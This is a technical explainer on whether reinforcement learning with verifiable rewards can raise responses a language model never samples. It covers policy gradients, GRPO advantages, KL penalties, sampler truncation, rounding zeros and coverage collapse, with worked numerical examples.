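# Support preservation: can reinforcement learning raise responses that a language model never samples?

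## How policy gradients and KL penalties change a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, and a user receives one response drawn at random from that distribution. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then adapt it to particular purposes in later stages. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

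Support preservation is the thesis that this kind of training cannot introduce a response that the model never produces. The algorithm learns only from the model's own responses, so, the argument goes, it can only make those responses more or less frequent. The name comes from probability theory, where the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero.

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way of training models on mathematics and programming. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a program checks each response and returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The model before this training is called the base model. In reinforcement learning, the model at any moment is called a policy, written π, and π(y|x)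 is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

### From scores to the probability of a response

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token v has the score $z_v$, its probability is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

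where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between scores matter: adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and raising one score takes probability from every other token. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and computes new scores for the next position, until it draws a token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it:

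$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about one in 23,000. The training formulas below use log-probabilities because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

### The policy gradient for a right-or-wrong reward

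Take a single prompt and let R(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then simply the success probability, the chance that one sampled response is correct:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

θ denotes the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To raise J, an algorithm needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in parameter space in which J increases fastest. The sum runs over every possible response, so it is too large to compute directly.

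A piece of calculus gets around this. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, an identity that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Substituting it into the gradient of J gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

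The last expression is an average over responses sampled from the policy. The algorithm estimates it by drawing some responses (rollouts) and scoring them, then adjusts θ slightly to raise the log-probability of the correct ones. This algorithm is REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method.

In this plain form a wrong rollout has no effect, since its reward of 0 cancels its term. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward. For a group of G rollouts the update becomes

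$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left( R(y_i) - b \right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With b between 0 and 1, the update raises the log-probability of correct rollouts and lowers that of wrong ones. The baseline does not change the direction of the update on average. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. The benefit is a less noisy estimate.

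Han and Hu's version of this proof requires that b not depend on the rollout it is compared with. The average reward of the other rollouts in the group meets that condition. They show that using the whole group's average, which violates it, only shrinks the estimate by the factor (G−1)/G, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for this. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the constant baseline that gives the least noisy estimate, which is not the plain mean reward but an average weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient.

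The update sums only over responses that the policy has sampled, and the case for support preservation starts from that fact. But each term in the sum changes θ, and in a real network the probability of every other response also depends on θ.

### The GRPO advantage

Much RLVR work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others drawn for the same prompt. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

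$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability.

With right-or-wrong rewards, if a fraction m of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. A lone success among many failures therefore receives a large positive weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When all the rollouts fail, the mean and standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else*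 (2026) notes, so every advantage is zero.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a prompt asks for the smallest prime number above 200, and the model can give only three responses. Response A, "203", and response B, "209", are wrong, since 203 is 7 × 29 and 209 is 11 × 19. Response C, "211", is correct. The base model gives A a probability of 60%, B 39% and C 1%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the policy is tabular, meaning that each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax over the three scores gives the probabilities.

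Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four A's, three B's and one C. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so C has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.38. (Some software divides by G−1 in the standard deviation, which would change these to 2.47 and −0.35.) Because GRPO advantages sum to zero within a group, the score of each response in a tabular policy changes by η/G times the summed advantages of its own rollouts. A learning rate of 1, deliberately large to make the effect visible, gives the following result.

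| Response | Probability before | Rollouts | Advantage of each | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("203", wrong) | 60.0% | 4 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 58.5% |
| B ("209", wrong) | 39.0% | 3 | −0.38 | −0.14 | 39.9% |
| C ("211", correct) | 1.0% | 1 | +2.65 | +0.33 | 1.64% |

One step made the correct response about 64% more likely. B also became slightly more likely even though its score fell, because A's score fell further and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

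Groups like that one are uncommon, because the chance that eight rollouts include C at least once is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every rollout is wrong, so every advantage is zero and the update on this prompt doesn't change the policy. The true gradient is still nonzero. For a tabular policy, the derivative of the success probability with respect to C's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of C, and this equals 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The average update can differ this much from the update computed on a finite sample, and several disagreements about support depend on which one a writer means.

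### The KL penalty

Many training runs add a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model makes unlikely. The quantity that training tries to maximize is then

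$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so the penalty weakens as β grows and vanishes in the limit. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention. Other papers use the coefficient for the strength itself. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, multiplies the divergence by a β of 0.04. This corresponds to a β of 25 here, but only loosely, because *DeepSeekMath* averages its penalty over tokens.

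In the gradient, the penalty is subtracted from the reward, so each sampled response is treated as if its reward were $R(y) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$. This reduces the reward for further raising the probability of a response that is already much more likely than it was under the reference model. On the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect. After the update in the table, the divergence from the base model is about 0.002. At β = 25, the penalty is therefore about 0.00008, compared with a gain in success probability of 0.0064. The policy that maximizes the whole objective has a closed form, which is the reference probabilities reweighted by reward.

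The KL penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a second model, learned from data, supplies the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that without the penalty the policy may drift away and exploit errors in the learned reward. A program that checks answers leaves fewer such errors to exploit, and some RLVR recipes omit the penalty. Yue and colleagues omitted it when they compared six algorithms. A limit that follows from the KL penalty therefore doesn't apply to those runs, and any limit on them has to be derived from the sampling alone.

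### Pass@k

Success probability describes a single attempt. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try repeatedly and record pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent samples with success probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In the example, the base model has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. The single update raises pass@1 to 1.64% and pass@100 to 81%.

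Experimenters do not know p, so they draw n responses to a question, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. The fraction is the share of selections of k responses from the n drawn that contain no correct one. Yue and colleagues average this figure over the questions of a benchmark, with n between 128 and 1,024 in most of their tests, and interpret the result as the proportion of questions the model can solve. They point out that the measure is weaker in mathematics, because a response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and more attempts mean more lucky guesses, so they inspected a subset of the responses by hand.

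### Three versions of the claim

The claim that reinforcement learning cannot raise responses that the model never samples can mean three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

In its strict form, support preservation means that a response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability throughout training. It concerns exact support, the set of responses with probability greater than zero. Wu and colleagues stated it as a theorem, reasoning that a response that never occurs contributes nothing to the gradient. They also note that softmax layers give every token a positive probability, so a language model's exact support includes every sequence of tokens it could write.

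A more practical reading is that a response too rare to be sampled stays too rare. This reading concerns the effective support, which is the set of responses the policy can be expected to produce within a stated number of samples, so the answer depends on that number. Suppose that C had a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a hundred. The exact support would be the same, but a run of 10,000 steps with eight rollouts each would have a chance of only about 0.00008 of drawing C even once, provided that nothing else changed its probability. At one in a hundred, the same number of draws from the base model would contain about 800 copies of C.

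The third version is that a question the base model never solves stays unsolved after training. A question can have a great many correct responses, each very rare, and its success probability is the sum of their probabilities. "Never" also has to be defined for a particular number of samples, k. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even sampling tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

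They are nonetheless the best-known proponents of a limit, concluding that the reasoning ability of models trained with current RLVR methods remains bounded by that of the base model. They argue that the space of possible responses is so vast that a model finds rewards only by staying close to what it learned in pre-training, because samples that stray from it are likely to be nonsense and earn nothing. They blame current methods rather than reinforcement learning itself, and suggest better exploration as a remedy. Wu and colleagues call the limit an "invisible leash", though in their paper's subtitle they say only that RLVR "may or may not" escape its origin.

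*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, takes the opposite position, with the subtitle "Prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries in large language models". Wu and colleagues summarize this position as saying that the apparent limit shows up only in specialized domains where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. Mingjie Liu and three other *ProRL* authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

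## When a response has probability exactly zero

Because a softmax never gives a token zero probability, a language model's exact support, the set of responses with positive probability, contains every finite response that the vocabulary can spell. The logits determine how small those probabilities can be. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, and the highest and lowest logits at some position differ by Δ. The denominator of the softmax has V terms, none larger than the exponential of the highest logit, so every token has a probability of at least

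$$\pi(v) \ge \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{V}$$

With 151,000 tokens and a gap of 40, this floor is about 3 × 10⁻²³. The probability of a response is a product of finitely many such numbers, so it is tiny but positive. Training changes the logits by finite amounts, so the same argument applies after each update, and the base and trained models have exactly the same support. Support preservation in the strict sense therefore holds, but it doesn't rule out any response, because none starts at probability zero. Probabilities of exactly zero come from the software that turns the network's logits into sampled text.

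### Masks and constrained decoding

Setting a token's logit to −∞ before the softmax gives the token a probability of exactly zero. Constrained decoding does this at every position. For example, if the output must be valid JSON, a program finds the tokens that could continue valid JSON and sets the logits of all the others to −∞.

The probability is zero only because of the mask. The network still computes a finite logit for the excluded token, and removing the mask restores a positive probability. While the mask stays in place, training can change the logit but not the zero probability. If a mask excluded the token "211" in the earlier example about prime numbers, no amount of training would make the model produce that token. The model might still write the number as three separate digits, which is a different response with the same answer.

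### Length limits

A training run also limits the number of tokens in a rollout. A correct response longer than this limit has probability zero under the sampling procedure, whatever probability the network gives it. When Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, about 30% of its responses reached the limit (*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*).

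With a 2,048-token limit, no update can make the complete long response appear in a rollout. Training can still change the probability the model assigns to it, because its first 2,048 tokens can appear in rollouts. If the scoring program counts unfinished responses as failures, the updates lower the probability of openings that a long correct solution may need. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, a 2026 paper on coding models, describes giving unfinished responses an advantage of zero instead, which keeps them out of the update. In either case, the sampling procedure causes the zero probability, and raising the limit removes it.

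### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small positive probability can round to zero. In the standard 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and a token's probability rounds to zero if its logit is 104 below the highest one. In the 16-bit format FP16, a gap of about 17.3 is enough. Because these zeros come from rounding, software can avoid them by working with the log-probability, which is an ordinary number such as −104. Training can also remove them, since any update to the network's shared parameters may narrow the gap.

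Sampling a token can also produce zeros. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number u, and picks the token whose interval contains u. Suppose u can only be a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). The interval of a token with probability 10⁻⁹ usually contains no such multiple, so the sampler usually cannot draw that token. In about one arrangement in 60, the interval does contain one, and the sampler draws the token about 60 times too often. Small changes in the other probabilities move the interval, so this zero appears and disappears during training.

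Most whole responses have zeros of this kind. A fixed model whose random-number generator starts from a 64-bit seed can give at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different responses to one prompt, but a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens allows 5 × 10²⁰ sequences of just four tokens. Nearly all the missing responses are so improbable that even a perfect sampler would not draw them during a training run.

Rounding has a larger practical effect because most training systems run two programs on the same weights. An inference engine samples the rollouts, and a separate trainer recomputes their probabilities and calculates the gradient. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities to differences in low-level routines, order of additions and numerical precision. The average difference in a token's probability is small, but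 according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest can reach 1.0, which means that one program gives the token a probability close to 1 and the other a probability close to 0. This can destabilize training, but it does not by itself permanently prevent the model from sampling a response.

### Top-k and top-p truncation

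Masks for truncation remove much more probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each position. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list whose total reaches p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. If S is the set of kept tokens and π(S) their total probability, the sampler draws from

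$$\mu(v) = \begin{cases} \pi(v)/\pi(S) & \text{if } v \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant, creates no zeros.

In this example, the model has just made a mistake in a solution, and the token "wait" would begin a correction. The sampler uses top-p with p = 0.95. The table gives the probabilities before and after a small change in the model.

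| Token | Model before | Sampler before | Model after | Sampler after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.58 | 0.598 |
| "then" | 0.26 | 0.271 | 0.26 | 0.268 |
| "but" | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| "wait" | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.031 |
| All others together | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The token "wait" has a probability of 0.03 both before and after the change. Before it, the first three tokens have a total probability of 0.96, which is above the required 0.95, so the list ends there and the sampler never draws "wait". After it, "so" has lost 0.02 to many rare tokens. The first three now total 0.94, and the list has to include "wait" to reach 0.95.

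The zero therefore comes from the sampler, and training can remove it without ever sampling "wait". Suppose rollouts containing "so" tend to fail, and updates lower its logit while the other logits stay the same. After that logit falls by slightly more than 0.4, "so" has a probability just under 0.50, "wait" has risen to 0.0375, and the sampler keeps "wait". This works even in a tabular policy, where tokens share no parameters. The argument that a response absent from the rollouts must stay absent therefore fails for a top-p sampler. An older algorithm, NLPO, makes such zeros last somewhat longer because it computes its top-p mask from a copy of the policy, which it refreshes only once every fixed number of updates (*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, 2022).

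A response has probability zero if truncation excludes any one of its tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens kept by top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 had an average total probability of 0.99. If every position lost exactly 1% of its probability, the truncated sampler could produce only about 0.004% of the 1,000-token responses that the full model would write. Many of the excluded responses probably differ from a permitted one only in wording, so the share of problems that become unsolvable is likely to be far smaller than the share of responses excluded.

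### Truncated rollouts with a full gradient

DeepSeek-AI argues in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that truncation is useful in reinforcement learning because it keeps training from optimizing extremely improbable tokens. But truncation causes a problem if the inference engine samples from the truncated distribution μ while the trainer computes the gradient of the full distribution π.

When the sampler draws token a and the rollout has advantage A, a gradient step changes the logit of every token v at that position by

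$$\Delta z_v = \eta A \left( \mathbf{1}[v = a] - \pi(v) \right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[v = a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. Now suppose the advantage has the same value c whichever token comes next. If the rollouts come from π, the average change is zero, which is why subtracting a constant baseline is harmless. If they come from μ, the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[\Delta z_v] = \eta c \left( \mu(v) - \pi(v) \right)$$

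In the "before" columns of the table, c = 1 raises the logit of "so" by 0.025η on average and lowers that of "wait" by 0.03η. With c = −1 the signs reverse. A positive constant moves the policy toward the truncated sampler, and a negative one moves it away. The logit of "wait" falls when the kept tokens succeed and rises when they fail, regardless of whether "wait" itself leads to correct answers.

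Subtracting the group's mean reward does not fully remove the constant, because it balances the advantages only over a prompt as a whole. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the expected advantage is positive at positions on the way to a correct answer and negative at positions after an error. Response length adds another imbalance if the loss gives every token in a group the same weight, because long responses then count for more. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, long responses also failed more often. When unfinished responses counted as failures, the net effect pushed the model away from the sampler and raised the probability of improbable tokens indiscriminately.

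In the two-billion-parameter model, this ended in collapse. With truncated rollouts and a full gradient, Wang and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token, rose from 0.30 to above 0.5 by step 17 in all three runs. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25, and to zero by step 50. So rare tokens can gain probability without being sampled, but here the gain was not selective enough to help.

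The usual correction for sampling from the wrong distribution is to multiply each token's contribution by its importance ratio, π/μ. For a kept token this ratio equals π(S), or 0.96 in the example, so the correction shrinks the unwanted push only slightly. For an excluded token μ is zero, so the token is never sampled and there is nothing to reweight. *Stale but Stable* (2026) identifies the violated condition as absolute continuity, which here means that the sampler can draw every token to which the trained policy gives positive probability. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 98% of the effect on entropy remained after correction with importance ratios.

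*DeepSeek-V3.2* solves the problem with Keep Sampling Mask. The system records which tokens the sampler kept at each position and applies the same mask in the trainer, so that both distributions cover the same tokens. In the example, the trainer would use the probabilities 0.625, 0.271 and 0.104, and "wait" would have zero probability and no direct gradient. DeepSeek-AI reports that top-p sampling with this mask kept the language of the responses consistent during training.

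Wang and colleagues prove that renormalizing over the kept tokens removes the unwanted push entirely, and they tested the correction on a nine-billion-parameter model. Ten training steps with the correction raised held-out accuracy from 78.7% to 84.2%, while ten steps without it lowered accuracy to 75.3%. Training without truncation reached 84.0%. All these runs started from a model that had already been through 20 steps of uncorrected training, so some of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage. Their trainer recalculated the set of kept tokens instead of storing it, and numerical differences left about 0.06% of the sampled tokens outside the recalculated set. They added those tokens back to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

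### Which zeros could matter in practice

Keeping the mask makes training stable, but it also makes the strict claim closer to true for each update. The update doesn't directly raise or lower an excluded token's logit, so the token can return only if the kept tokens lose probability or if changes to shared parameters raise its logit. When every rollout for a prompt fails, all the advantages are zero, so that prompt's update changes neither the kept tokens' probabilities nor the excluded token's logit. Unless training on other prompts changes which tokens pass the cutoff, the response's probability stays at zero however many rollouts the run draws.

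Truncation is the source of zeros most likely to prevent a model from learning a solution it could otherwise have learned. Without it, 64 rollouts that reached the position in the table would have an 86% chance of including "wait" at least once. Truncation makes that chance zero for any number of rollouts until the cutoff moves. Rounding mostly excludes responses that no run would have sampled anyway. Fixed masks and length limits can exclude probable responses for a whole run, but developers set them deliberately and can lift them.

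Zero probabilities caused by truncation are also easy to avoid. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* switched truncation off during rollouts, so the sampler could choose any token in the vocabulary. A response that needs "wait" then has a positive probability from the first step, and whether it gets sampled during training depends on how rare the rest of the response is.

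## What the KL penalty rules out and what it allows

Without truncation, every response has a positive probability, so learning only from sampled responses rules none of them out for certain. The KL penalty is a separate reason to expect a limit on how much training can raise rare responses, because it lowers the objective whenever the policy moves away from the reference model. How tight that limit is depends on how fast the penalty grows as a response becomes rarer under the reference model.

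### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose the policy could be any distribution over responses to a prompt. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each one by the exponential of β times the reward, and divide by the total Z so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(y)}$$

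Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. Solving the formula for R(y) and substituting the result into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term with log Z is the same for every policy. The last divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and credits the connection with Bayesian inference to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior.

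With a right-or-wrong reward, the evidence multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^\beta$, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The same result follows from the KL penalty. If the policy gives positive probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference model, the KL divergence includes the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, so the objective is minus infinity. The optimum therefore preserves exact support. But the reference model's softmax gives every token positive probability, so this excludes nothing unless someone masks tokens in the reference model. Any positive prior, however small, can grow if the evidence is strong enough.

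### The cost of making a rare success common

Let c be the total probability of all correct responses under the reference model, and ρ their total probability at the optimum. The tilt multiplies the odds, so

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = e^{\beta}\, \frac{c}{1-c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta = \log \frac{\rho\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-\rho)}$$

The divergence from the reference model is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \rho \log\frac{\rho}{c} + (1-\rho) \log\frac{1-\rho}{1-c}$$

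The table gives both quantities for two levels of success. The unit of divergence is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

| Correct probability under the reference model | β for 50% success | KL in nats | β for 99% success | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 6.2 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 20.5 |
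| 1 in 10²⁰ | 46.1 | 22.3 | 50.6 | 45.5 |

The KL penalty for raising a response is infinite if the response starts at zero probability, but otherwise it grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If the correct responses are a thousand times rarer, reaching 50% success requires a β that is 6.9 higher and a KL divergence that is about 3.5 nats larger. At a β of 25, roughly equivalent to the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy raises a success probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to one half.

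Wu and colleagues show that, among all distributions with a given average reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Raising the success probability from one in a million to one half therefore requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, which averages about 0.006 nats per token for a response of 1,000 tokens. The objective divides this divergence by β, so at β = 13.8 the penalty is 0.45, compared with a gain of 0.5 in success probability.

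A strong penalty does limit how much training can raise the probability of rare successes. With the same one-in-a-million start, the optimum has a success probability of only 0.015% at β = 5 and 2.2% at β = 10. Whether the penalty is a serious obstacle therefore depends on its coefficient, which a developer can change.

### Which correct responses gain

The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, ρ/c. Correct responses therefore keep their proportions to one another, and so do wrong ones. In the earlier example about prime numbers, a β of 4.6 raises the probability of the correct "211" from 1% to 50%, and lowers "203" from 60% to 30.3% and "209" from 39% to 19.7%.

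A rare correct response can rise much less than the table suggests if the same question also has a common correct response, because the optimum keeps their proportions fixed. Suppose a familiar method solves a problem in 10% of attempts and an unusual method solves it in one attempt per million. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the optimum multiplies both probabilities by at most ten, so the unusual method succeeds in at most one attempt in 100,000. If the unusual method were the only one that worked, the same penalty could let it become the usual response.

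The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^\beta/Z$, which is at least 1 because Z is never larger than $e^\beta$. So ρ is at least c, and since $1-(1-p)^k$ rises with p, the tilt cannot lower pass@k on any prompt for any k. Wu and colleagues claimed in an appendix that pass@k can fall for large k because tilting may reduce the probability of rare correct responses, but the same factor applies to those responses. When trained models do lose solutions that their base models could find, the cause must be how training departs from this optimum.

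### Why entropy can rise

Wu and colleagues also stated as a theorem that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the distribution over responses unless the reward is constant. A case with two responses refutes this. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong response a probability of 0.9 and a correct one 0.1. A β of log 9, or about 2.2, makes both probabilities 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.325 nats to 0.693, the maximum for two responses.

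The error is in a single line of their proof. Writing H for entropy, they rearranged the definition of KL divergence into

$$H(\pi) = H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The correct rearrangement is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The sum averages the reference model's log-probabilities over responses from the new policy, whereas H(π_ref) averages them over responses from the reference model. The two averages agree if the reference distribution is uniform, but they generally differ. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.511 nats, so the faulty formula gives an entropy of −0.186, which is impossible because discrete entropy is never negative. The correct formula gives 1.204 − 0.511 = 0.693.

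Differentiating the entropy with respect to β shows that entropy rises with β as long as the policy's correct responses have a lower average log-probability than its wrong ones, and falls when they have a higher one. Entropy is therefore likely to rise at first on a question that the model rarely answers correctly. In the two-response case, entropy falls again after the correct response's probability passes 50%, and is only 0.056 nats at 99%. Wu and colleagues measured a fall in the diversity of final answers after RLVR in particular training runs, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

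### How training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it, and point out that the network may be unable to produce the target with any setting of its parameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes training as approaching the Bayesian equivalence as it converges. Actual runs stop after a limited number of steps, so they may not reach it.

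Sampling is another obstacle, because training estimates both the reward and the penalty from rollouts. If the correct responses have a total probability of one in a million, 80,000 rollouts from the reference model have about an 8% chance of containing at least one. The optimal policy at β = 13.8 succeeds half the time, but a tabular policy gets no signal about which response to raise until it samples a success. When every rollout in a group fails, only the penalty contributes to the update, and it moves the policy back toward the reference model.

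The penalty also does little to protect rare correct responses from being lost during training. The KL divergence weights each response by its probability under the current policy, so a response that disappears drops out of the sum. Removing a one-in-a-million response from the reference distribution and rescaling the rest produces a divergence of only about one millionth of a nat. The optimal policy would keep the response, but if noisy updates lower its probability, the penalty does almost nothing to restore it.

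*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful recipes for training reasoning models without the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues treat such runs as the limit of the tilt as β goes to infinity. In that limit, the optimum is the reference distribution restricted to correct responses, with their relative proportions unchanged. They conclude that training stays anchored to the base model even without a penalty.

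The mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion. Without the penalty, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses has an average reward of 1. This includes both the filtered reference distribution and a policy that always writes the same correct response. The objective scores them equally, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Korbak and colleagues describe how maximizing reward alone can collapse a model onto a small set of sequences, and they value the penalty because it preserves the original model's variety.

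According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. That observation comes from training on human preferences, so it may not apply to RLVR.

### A path that loses the best response

Huang and colleagues prove that training can go badly wrong on the way to a good optimum even when nothing is left to chance. They measure a policy's response coverage by the expected number of samples needed to obtain an optimal response, averaged over prompts:

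$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ \frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt x, and a smaller C means better coverage. An algorithm is called coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the base model's C and other quantities.

Their theorem on coverage collapse concerns a tabular policy and REINFORCE with exact gradients, so sampling noise and shared parameters play no part. There is one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/6, and the runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3. A large number of responses with zero reward, at least 1/ε of them, share the remaining half. The base model therefore needs only six samples on average to produce the best response. Huang and colleagues ask how long training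 takes to come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. They prove that, for any strength of the KL penalty and any learning rate α up to 1/5, the policy must first pass through a stage at which

$$C_\pi > \tfrac{1}{7}\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

and that the number of steps is at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})} / (630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$.

For ε = 0.001, the probability of the best response must fall from 16.7% to below 0.26% before it recovers, and training takes at least about 680 steps at the highest permitted learning rate. For ε = 0.0001, the probability must fall below 10⁻¹⁰, and the minimum is about 57 billion steps. For ε = 0.01, the bound is less than one step and therefore uninformative. The theorem concerns how many steps training needs to get extremely close to the maximum when a slightly worse response is already more common.

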